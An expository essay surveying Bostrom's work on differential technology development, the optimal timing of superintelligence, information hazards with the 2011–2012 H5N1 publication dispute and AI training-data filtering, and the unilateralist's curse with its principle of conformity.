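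Bostrom thought the state risk was low. The reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, from an online group that read the book in 2014 and 2015, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and see no sign of any civilization spreading among them. Something must therefore stop almost all of those stars from producing a civilization that spreads, and that barrier may lie ahead of humanity. It probably isn't a runaway AI, since an AI that took over a galaxy would be as visible as the species that built it. Amodei concluded that unknown dangers before AI deserve more weight, which makes waiting look worse. A reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread. The barrier might also lie in the past, for example if life rarely begins.

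### The 2014 guesses

In the talk where he introduced signposts, Bostrom used this reasoning to judge whether he would want more or less of particular technologies. He guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because faster computers bring AI sooner, leave less time to prepare, and let people build AI by brute force with less understanding of what they are doing. In the book he added that if a great deal of computing power is already available when the first AI arrives, the AI can improve very quickly and small, careless projects can compete. But computers also made the internet possible, which helped people who worry about AI find each other. Bostrom thought existing hardware was good enough for most such uses. Amodei answered that people in the 1800s could have thought the same about their machines. Bostrom's own doubt was that people might want to try AI as soon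 as possible if something else were about to destroy humanity.

He was less sure about whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software. He guessed that it should not get more funding, though his colleagues were divided. An emulation might inherit human values, and researchers would be better able to predict its behavior than that of an AI built from scratch. However, human values are often not very nice, and nobody knows how a modified emulation would act. Emulation research might also produce "neuromorphic" AI first, which uses some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person. Even if emulation succeeded, humanity might later have to go through a second transition, to AI.

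Bostrom wanted faster progress in biological cognitive enhancement. Smarter researchers would develop AI sooner, but he expected them to help even more with controlling it, because that problem depends on foresight and allows little trial and error. He wanted AI itself to arrive somewhat later than it would by default. He also wanted the leading project to be far ahead of the second, ideally by many years, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures.

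Synthetic biology looked bad to him because it might make new weapons possible, but it could also contribute to cognitive enhancement, so he expected a difficult trade-off. He was undecided about economic growth because it speeds up both dangerous and protective research. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it raises near-term risk, because societies spend more on safety as they get richer. This argument works better for dangers that build up over time than for a single dangerous step.

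### Can people stop a technology?

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks the belief that technologies are inevitable is wrong, or at least exaggerated. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine might destroy the world should at least consider not building it. She listed technologies that people have abandoned or held back despite their apparent value. Scientists have barely pursued cloning humans or genetically modifying babies in any country, even without a treaty. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s into the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Her other examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

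None of this refutes the completion conjecture. The vaccine trials eventually resumed, and someone may still clone a person in 2150. But restraint lasting 30 years or more would matter to anyone making policy now. The list probably also understates how often restraint happens, since a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. AI differs from many of these cases, though, because companies and armies expect large and immediate gains from it, whereas a country loses little by doing without human cloning.

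Believing that a technology is inevitable can also make it so. If every laboratory builds a system because it expects a rival to build it anyway, each can point to the others as proof. Bostrom noticed in *Superintelligence* that scientists similarly often object that cutting their funding is futile because others will do the work, but hardly ever turn down an increase on the grounds that others would have done the work without it. The conjecture doesn't support the laboratories' reasoning, because it is about what happens eventually. A laboratory that holds back this year may allow years of preparation even if someone does build the system in the end.

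### Telling protection from danger

Differential development also requires people to know which technologies are protective, which can be hard to judge. A brain emulation program meant to produce a safer kind of mind might produce a more dangerous one. AI safety research is hard to classify too, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the whole field.

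In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Sandberg, tried to make the principle more usable. They described it as judging technologies by their effects on each other and then changing their relative timing. They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as a better containment system for a virus laboratory, make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people against it. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, offer similar benefits at lower risk, and governments have already promoted low-emission energy in this way. The approach only works if people can foresee the effects and influence the timing, which Sandbrink and colleagues thought possible in some cases. They also thought it could help after a harmful technology had spread, as coal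 had long before solar panels became cheap.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". Buterin wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, including better protection against disease, hacking and misinformation. He argues that where defense is easy, people can stay safe without submitting to a powerful central authority. Asking whether a technology favors defenders is a simpler test than Bostrom's. Clean indoor air passes because it protects everyone in the room and is very hard to turn into a weapon, while a tool for finding flaws in software can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

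Superintelligence is the difficult case for Buterin, because air filters and secure software may not protect anyone from an AI much cleverer than its makers. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discussed more direct ways to slow AI in case it advanced too fast for defenses to keep up. One was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

Policy writers have since made related proposals. *Preparing for launch*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that the order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which capabilities arrive, and that the United States should speed up the defensive ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies the idea inside AI companies. It proposes that if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would reward companies for moving resources from the riskiest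 work to making further automation safer.

### The 2026 paper on timing

In early 2026 Bostrom returned to the question of when superintelligence should come. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die at once in an operation but will die anyway without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

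The paper adopts a person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

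(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The next model allows for waiting. People now face a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and after a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The chance of catastrophe begins at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is then

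t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should wait while another year of safety work cuts the AI risk by more than the year's ordinary deaths cost them. The LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
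|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

An early launch is better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress justifies a short delay, since the work is soon done. Under the formula, the optimal launch date also comes well before AI is safe. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that date arrives when the chance that AI kills everyone has fallen to about 19 percent.

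Bostrom then varies the assumptions and concludes that the basic result survives. Within the model, the finding that high risks can be worth taking holds up fairly well, but the best launch date can change drastically. If AI carries a 50 percent risk and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the first model is to launch now. If people also value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, it is best never to launch. If, in addition, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. By Bostrom's formula, the 3 percent discount alone lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

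A more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level abilities across the board) from a deliberate pause before its release. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent a year for the following year, after which progress slows. Those 16 months cut the risk roughly in half. If AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50 percent, and safety improves by 10 percent a year until AGI arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the approach to AGI, doing so would often be best in the model, because the productive period would start sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Without the assumed burst of progress,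 there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI.

He adds safety tests, so that people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another they shorten the pause by two years and slightly raise the risk. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the recommended delay.

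### A change of mind?

Bostrom's earlier work was more favorable to delay. In 2003 he argued that a little more safety could be worth millions of years of delay, and in 2014 he wanted AI to come more slowly. Most of the difference comes from the moral premise. The 2003 argument counts everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 model gives no weight to future generations, so extinction is only as bad as the deaths of the people alive at the time. He had already written in *Superintelligence* that a person-affecting view favors speed. In LessWrong comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might deserve seats in a moral parliament. He had planned a companion analysis based on existential risk but set it aside.

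Critics in the same discussion objected that this premise settles the answer in advance, because if humanity may gamble everything on long lives for the present generation, and only AI can provide them, then it should gamble on AI. One critic added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everyone's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that philosophers routinely work out what follows from positions they don't hold, and that his older papers had done the same for the opposite view. He also thought governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. His critics accepted that people care less about the future than the present, but said that few are indifferent to human extinction.

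One participant credits a similar objection to the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. Besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to do well and the world to continue, and the model leaves those wishes out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in the analysis he had postponed. Leaving out that wish is a large omission, since it may be the main reason ordinary people would reject a 19 percent chance of extinction.

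Other readers disputed the list of outcomes. The model treats a failed launch as death, but AI could also let a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. If failure were bad enough to cancel out 1,400 years of good life, the 97 percent limit would fall to about 49 percent. Some asked why Bostrom had not compared AI with other ways of extending life. He says that if people expected deaths from aging to drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI, but he gives no estimate of how likely such a drop is. In the discussion he agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and said progress had so far been slow.

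Critics also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for going faster. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a headline ending "so we should go for it". He also mentioned the case for slowing down at the end. Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development, a shift to military projects and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

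Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start for safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. In 2014 he hoped that the lead would be many years, but by 2026 he estimated it at a few months, too short for the 16-month pause that is often best in his model. A longer pause would require rivals to stop together. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the data centers are idle.

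## Information hazards: the 2011 typology and its use in biology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information, by spreading or possibly spreading, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Anyone who wants to delay a dangerous technology has to consider the knowledge behind it as well as the equipment, because inspectors can check whether a data center is idle but can't easily find out who has read a paper.

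Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes lies and mistakes, such as a false report that a poisonous drug is safe. He thought many of the harms from false information were obvious, while people tended to overlook the harms from true information. He also excluded commands. A dictator who orders an invasion does harm with words, but the harm doesn't come from what anyone learns. Whether information is a hazard can depend on whose side one takes. If the police learn where a burglar is hiding, this harms the burglar but helps nearly everyone else.

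Bostrom set out only to list ways in which true information can do harm. He did not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or whether the benefits of the information outweigh them. He said that anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to answer those questions first.

### How the information travels

One of his two classifications is by the way information passes between people. It has six modes:

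- Data hazard: specific details create the risk, as with a blueprint for a hydrogen bomb or the combination of a safe.
- Idea hazard: the general idea is enough. Once physicists knew that nuclear fission could power a bomb, a capable team could work out the details.
- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but someone points out that it matters. A travel writer who praises a quiet beach may fill it with tourists, although it was on every map.
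- Template hazard: people copy an example, often without noticing, as when a teenager picks up the habits of bad company.
- Signaling hazard: an action reveals something about the person who does it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves.
- Evocation hazard: the manner of telling does the damage. A vivid description of a fine wine may tempt a recovering alcoholic more than its name on a price list.

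The mode affects whether secrecy can work. A government can lock up a blueprint, but after Hiroshima every other government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and that knowledge alone made trying to build one more worthwhile.

Attention is even harder to control. An attacker has many ways to do harm and must search for a good one, so defenders who publish a list of their worst weaknesses make that search easier. Clumsy attempts to hide something can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom recognized that his own field might have this problem, since researchers who think about existential risks will want to share any good ideas they have. He wrote only that "one likes to believe" such research does more good than harm.

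### What harm it does

The other classification is by effect, and many of its types have nothing to do with weapons. One is the spoiler hazard, which Bostrom puts among the risks to valuable states and activities. When his father missed a football match because he was at work, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather had seen the match live and could never resist dropping hints. The biasing hazard is among the risks of irrationality and error. In one experiment, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries there are in Africa, although the wheel was plainly irrelevant. One risk from information technology is that a government may build a database of its citizens that works as intended, and a later government may use it to hunt down opponents.

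His example of a risk to social organization is less obvious. Drivers on their way to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the route, with a two-in-three chance of being right. The first two drivers turn left. The third remembers that the festival is to the right, but he trusts their two memories over his own and turns left, as does everyone behind him. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two drivers were both wrong, in which case everyone gets lost. If thick fog hid the cars ahead, about two-thirds of the drivers would go the correct way. Seeing which way others turned can therefore make the group worse off, even though the information is true and nobody is hostile or foolish.

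Enemy hazard, one of the adversarial risks, is the danger that an enemy will become stronger by learning something. Bostrom's main example is military research. A country develops a weapon, its rival steals or copies the design, and the country faces its own invention in the next war. Inventing faster may not protect the leading country if its secrets leak faster as its lead grows.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the leader can never keep more than one generation of weapons secret. If it introduces a new generation every ten years, then after 30 years it has third-generation weapons and its rival has second-generation ones. If it works twice as fast, it has sixth-generation weapons by then and its rival has fifth-generation ones. The lead is still one generation, but a war would probably be much more destructive. If nobody can improve on the sixth generation, the rival also catches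 up after 35 years instead of 70. A leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may do best to advance as slowly as it safely can.

A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities, some of which cause harm through accidents or misuse, even without a particular enemy. Many people became physicists for the joy of discovery, and their work led to bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom did not condemn everyone who worked on the bomb, since many feared that Hitler would get it first. He mentioned that Richard Feynman considered his own decision to join the project justified, but thought he had failed morally by not reconsidering it once the Allies could defeat Germany without the bomb.

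Bostrom thought that early physicists had some excuse for not foreseeing what basic research could lead to, but that scientists who know this history have much less. He suspected that biology might now be where physics was before the Second World War. The category of development hazards is very broad. It includes even medical advances that save infants, because they could contribute to overpopulation, though Bostrom stressed that such a risk does not make an advance bad on balance. If his technological completion conjecture is right, withholding a discovery usually only delays the technology it would lead to.

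### Secrecy and its alternatives

Bostrom argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information is so useful that people may produce too little of it even after counting all the harm. Ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge. When a response is needed, people can put less effort into finding or spreading the information, as moviegoers do when they skip reviews, or they can change how they present it. Sometimes the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, and then more information helps. Other problems need a change of policy. For example, if genetic tests told people which diseases they would get but insurers could not see the results, the people buying health insurance would mostly be those who expected to get sick, and prices would soar. Publicly funded care for everyone would avoid this problem.

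He was suspicious of secrecy because it has often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in his essay *The Weapon of Openness* that access to deeper secrets gives people status inside secretive organizations and is the main source of power for many insiders. Such people will naturally see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz also argued that a country which is open about its technology in peacetime will end up militarily stronger, even if its rivals keep their secrets. The people who are best informed about a secret may therefore also have the strongest personal reasons to keep it, though neither argument shows that a particular secret is harmless.

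Bostrom ended the paper with two opposite policies and did not choose between them. Under one, society would stop treating every search for truth as good and would decide which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Because scholars nearly always think their own field deserves support, outsiders would have to take part in these decisions, and voters might gain more influence over research.

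Under the other policy, society would accept that true information sometimes does harm but would still defend free inquiry, because attempts to control it are more dangerous. Supporters might also hope for a society so transparent that everyone, including the authorities, is observed and nobody can prepare an attack unseen. Bostrom noted that perhaps the best argument for this policy itself relies on an information hazard. Norms of honesty and open inquiry are fragile, and people may stop respecting them if they see others making convenient exceptions.

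### The bird flu papers

Scientists faced this choice later in 2011, when two teams tried to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

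The United States had funded the work, and officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The advice had no legal force, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but both journals held the papers back.

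In Bostrom's terms, the board was treating the papers as a data hazard. It still wanted the public to learn the general result, as a warning to health agencies that the virus could cause a pandemic. By then it was too late to keep the idea secret. Fouchier had described his experiment at a conference in September, and the press had reported his remark that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). The argument over whether to publish brought the work even more attention.

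In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva called for full publication. The board met again in late March, read the revised papers, questioned the researchers and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future. They expected the results to help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's results could be misused directly, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of them. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about facts, and only partly about the value of openness.

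The board had wanted to publish the conclusions and share the details with health experts who needed them. Board member Ken Berns explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for sharing them and no agency willing to run one. Without such a system, leaving out the details would have kept them from nearly everyone. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* followed later that year.

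Both sides on the board agreed that someone should build a secure way to share sensitive results. The board also said reviewers should look for such problems early in a project, because several people already know the results by the time a manuscript is ready. American agencies have since reviewed some projects of this type before funding them. Epstein notes that the policies behind these reviews, including the 2024 version, do not cover privately funded research.

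### Who would use it, and what for

The institute's researchers later returned to the case in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which applied Bostrom's concept to biology. The article went online in November 2018 and appeared in a journal issue in 2019. Its co-authors included Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and, from Johns Hopkins University, Gigi Gronvall.

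Their main objection is to the usual picture of a single scale from openness to secrecy. How dangerous a finding is depends partly on who might misuse it. An easily discovered fact is fairly safe to publish if the only likely attackers are a few expert teams, who probably know it already or soon will. Publishing it can be dangerous if there are many unskilled attackers, since most of them would never have found it themselves.

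People trying to prevent attacks can also create attention hazards by drawing interest to biological weapons. When Western powers publicly renounced these weapons in the 1920s, Japan concluded that those powers thought them useful and began to develop its own. Al-Qaeda similarly started a biological program because American officials were worried about bioterrorism.

In a 2013 case, secrecy did harm by delaying the correction of a mistake. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop a treatment, which meant few laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first team had thought and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it.

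Of the questions Lewis and colleagues offer for judging a finding, the most important is how much it adds to what people can already find out. If an attack would require several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish, and a finding is less dangerous when many other pieces are still missing. A finding can also become more dangerous later if the equipment needed to use it gets cheaper. They add that uncertainty should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. Their toxin case shows a weakness in this rule, since caution also stopped researchers from resolving the uncertainty. They partly allow for this by saying that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

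They recommend that researchers think about these questions before starting work, ask how much the result would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and then release it in the way that puts malicious people at the greatest relative disadvantage. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that publishing a flu study in full would be expected to save 100,000 lives by helping health agencies but cause 150,000 deaths by helping attackers. Complete secrecy would do neither. Sharing the study only with laboratories that had passed a background check might save 70,000 lives and cause 20,000 deaths. Secrecy would then be better than full publication, but controlled sharing would be better than both.

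This still requires someone to estimate the numbers. In the flu case, it is also unclear whom secrecy would disadvantage. Withholding the results hinders terrorists but also makes it harder to catch a natural pandemic early, so Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors. They would demand a stronger reason to publish work on an engineered version of smallpox, which in the worst case would threaten civilization, than work on the toxin, which they thought more suited to terrorism than to killing on a huge scale.

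### Objections to the concept

A common complaint is that people can end a discussion by calling something an information hazard. The definition requires only a risk, so the label fits almost any discovery. An explanatory post written for the research group Convergence Analysis advises against applying the label to all of biology, and suggests "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. One reader replied that the concept would become almost empty without this distinction, and proposed asking how far a piece of research is from any concrete danger. People who use the label should then be able to say roughly what could go wrong.

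However, a full explanation may itself be dangerous to publish, so outsiders often can't check the claim. Kantrowitz's warning about insiders matters most in these cases. The usual answer is to let independent reviewers see the evidence in private, which can work to some extent. In the H5N1 review, the board changed its advice after hearing from the researchers and outside experts, but the public had to take the classified briefing on trust. Reviewers who regularly see secrets may also come to think like insiders. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the EA Forum, suggest that people can sometimes get most of the benefit of a risky idea by telling one well-chosen researcher, who can also say whether the worry is exaggerated. But private sharing doesn't guarantee secrecy, since any one person who disagrees with the others can publish.

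Critics also object that a list of hazards does not tell anyone what to do. Bostrom never said it would, and later writers have tried to provide that guidance. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American research organization RAND, starts from his definition and criticizes earlier work for not providing a usable procedure. Under its proposal, researchers answer a set of questions before, during and at the end of a project. Projects that raise no concern go through quickly. The others receive scores for the likelihood and impact of misuse, and their position in a five-by-five grid determines whether the recommendation is to publish freely, to leave out some methods or data, or, in rare cases, to stop.

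A fixed procedure makes decisions easier to compare and makes it harder to claim a hazard without giving reasons, but it can't settle the factual disputes behind the scores. All 18 voting members of the NSABB considered the same two papers and still disagreed about whether one of them was dangerous. If they had used a scoring grid, six would have given that paper a high score and twelve a lower one.

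### Biological data and AI models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI training data, in some cases by removing dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can serve both good and harmful purposes. As a precaution, it was published without the filtered dataset. The protection from filtering may not last once anyone can download a model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out data on viruses selectively weakened the models' abilities with viral proteins, but that further training could restore them.

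Filtering is also difficult because, as Lewis and colleagues described, no clear line separates dangerous biology from the rest. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where harmful and harmless knowledge share words and concepts. It proposes marking dangerous passages in the training data instead of removing them, so that the model learns what to refuse to discuss. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a test of whether models can refuse dangerous requests without refusing useful scientific ones. These safeguards work only if users can't remove them, which is one reason AI companies sometimes restrict access to whole models.

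Another approach is to control the data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of protection for biological data. The vast majority would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. At the highest levels, approved researchers could run programs on the data inside a secure system but not remove it. This resembles the controlled sharing that the NSABB wanted in 2012 but could not find anyone to run. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. The proposal focuses on new data because nobody can withdraw what is already on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes.

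Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on the assumption that a model needs particular kinds of data to acquire particular dangerous abilities. If models can acquire the same abilities from large amounts of ordinary data, the levels will have to change. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, since sharing it quickly can then save many lives. But the data would remain public after the outbreak ended, so officials would have to decide during an emergency whether to give up control of it permanently.

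## The unilateralist's curse: a model of well-meant action by many

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which its staff had pieced together themselves. Until then, probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but they believed that secrecy let a small security elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk. Their decision to publish was enough to override the restraint of all four governments.

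In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the article as an example of a general problem they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning agents can act alone, harmful actions happen too often, because the most optimistic agent decides whether the action is taken.

They think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, was wrong to have a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

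The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a more ambiguous case. He realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

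### The model

Suppose that any one of N agents can carry out a project whose true value to everyone is V. Nobody knows V, but each agent has an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. All the agents want what is best for everyone, and each acts if her estimate is above zero. The project goes ahead if even one agent acts.

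Let F(x) be the probability that an agent's error is no greater than x. If V is negative, an agent holds back as long as her error is too small to lift her estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that somebody goes ahead with the harmful project is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then F(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is 29 percent with two agents, 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. With twenty agents, the chance is 97 percent.

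Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the average estimate is correct. But a harmful project goes ahead if just one agent mistakenly judges it to be good, while a good project is stopped only if every agent makes the opposite mistake. If V were +1, the chance that all five agents would underestimate the project badly enough to stop it is about one in 10,000.

Agents are less likely to undertake a very harmful project by mistake, since it takes a larger error to make it look good. At V = −2, the chance that at least one of five agents acts is 11 percent, though it still approaches certainty as more agents join. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes an exception. If there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be, and the project's harm exceeds that limit, nobody will act, however many people could.

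Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. If several oil companies bid for a field and each makes its own estimate of the oil in it, the company with the highest estimate usually wins, and it has probably paid too much. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, the overoptimistic bidder harms mainly itself.

The unilateralist's curse and Condorcet's jury theorem can both hold for the same group, although they seem to conflict. The theorem says that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. In the example with five agents and V = −1, a majority would wrongly approve the project only about 3 percent of the time. A majority vote depends on the estimates in the middle of the group, which tend to get closer to the truth as the group grows, whereas unilateral action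 depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further above the truth.

### Vetoes

If every agent must agree before a project can start, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic agent's judgment. When any of five people can block a project worth +1, it has a 58 percent chance of being blocked, the same as the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead when any of them can start it. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he stays in the underworld.

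Bostrom and his co-authors also mention the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes simply serve national interests, but countries usually defend them by appealing to the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it said that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would impede peace talks.

People cannot escape the curse just by giving everyone a veto. In 2012, the American biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 to publish the revised bird flu paper. If the board had required unanimity, any one of the six opponents could have blocked publication, and if each member had been able to publish alone, any one of the twelve supporters could have released the paper.

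### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people acting for the common good, each of whom could start or block something alone, should reduce how often they do so by enough to cancel the curse. The principle does not require a particular method, and they describe three ways to satisfy it.

The simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse is collective deliberation, in which people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is often impractical because the people involved may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the act in dispute, as with a dangerous laboratory discovery. People can also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

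Another remedy is what the paper calls meta-rationality, where each agent corrects her own estimate for the curse. Sensible bidders make a similar correction in auctions by bidding less than they think the item is worth. An agent should ask what the project is worth supposing that everyone else has decided against it, because only then does her choice make a difference. If everyone else has declined, she is probably too optimistic.

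The more agents there are, the more cautious each should be. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that the values of projects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in agents' estimates do too. Every agent knows this, how many others there are, and that they all follow the same rule. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above 1.

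Each of the four agents should act only if she estimates the project's value to be at least 1. With an estimate of 1, an agent who ignored the other three but allowed for her own error would already expect the project to be worth 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that the four carry out a project worth −1 from 50 to 9 percent, but it raises the chance that they miss a project worth +1 from almost zero to about 6 percent.

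Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can usually make this calculation. The value of a real project is rarely a single number, and nobody knows the distribution it came from. But the general idea is still usable. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems that might be able to suffer, applies it to timing. A group that is the first to launch a political campaign should suspect that it is too early, since the others have looked at the same question and are still waiting.

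The remaining way is moral deference, where people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person will work. Even letting only the tallest person decide would bring the chance of the mistake in the five-agent example back down to 16 percent. More realistic rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, when a vote is impossible, to act only if one believes a majority would be in favor.

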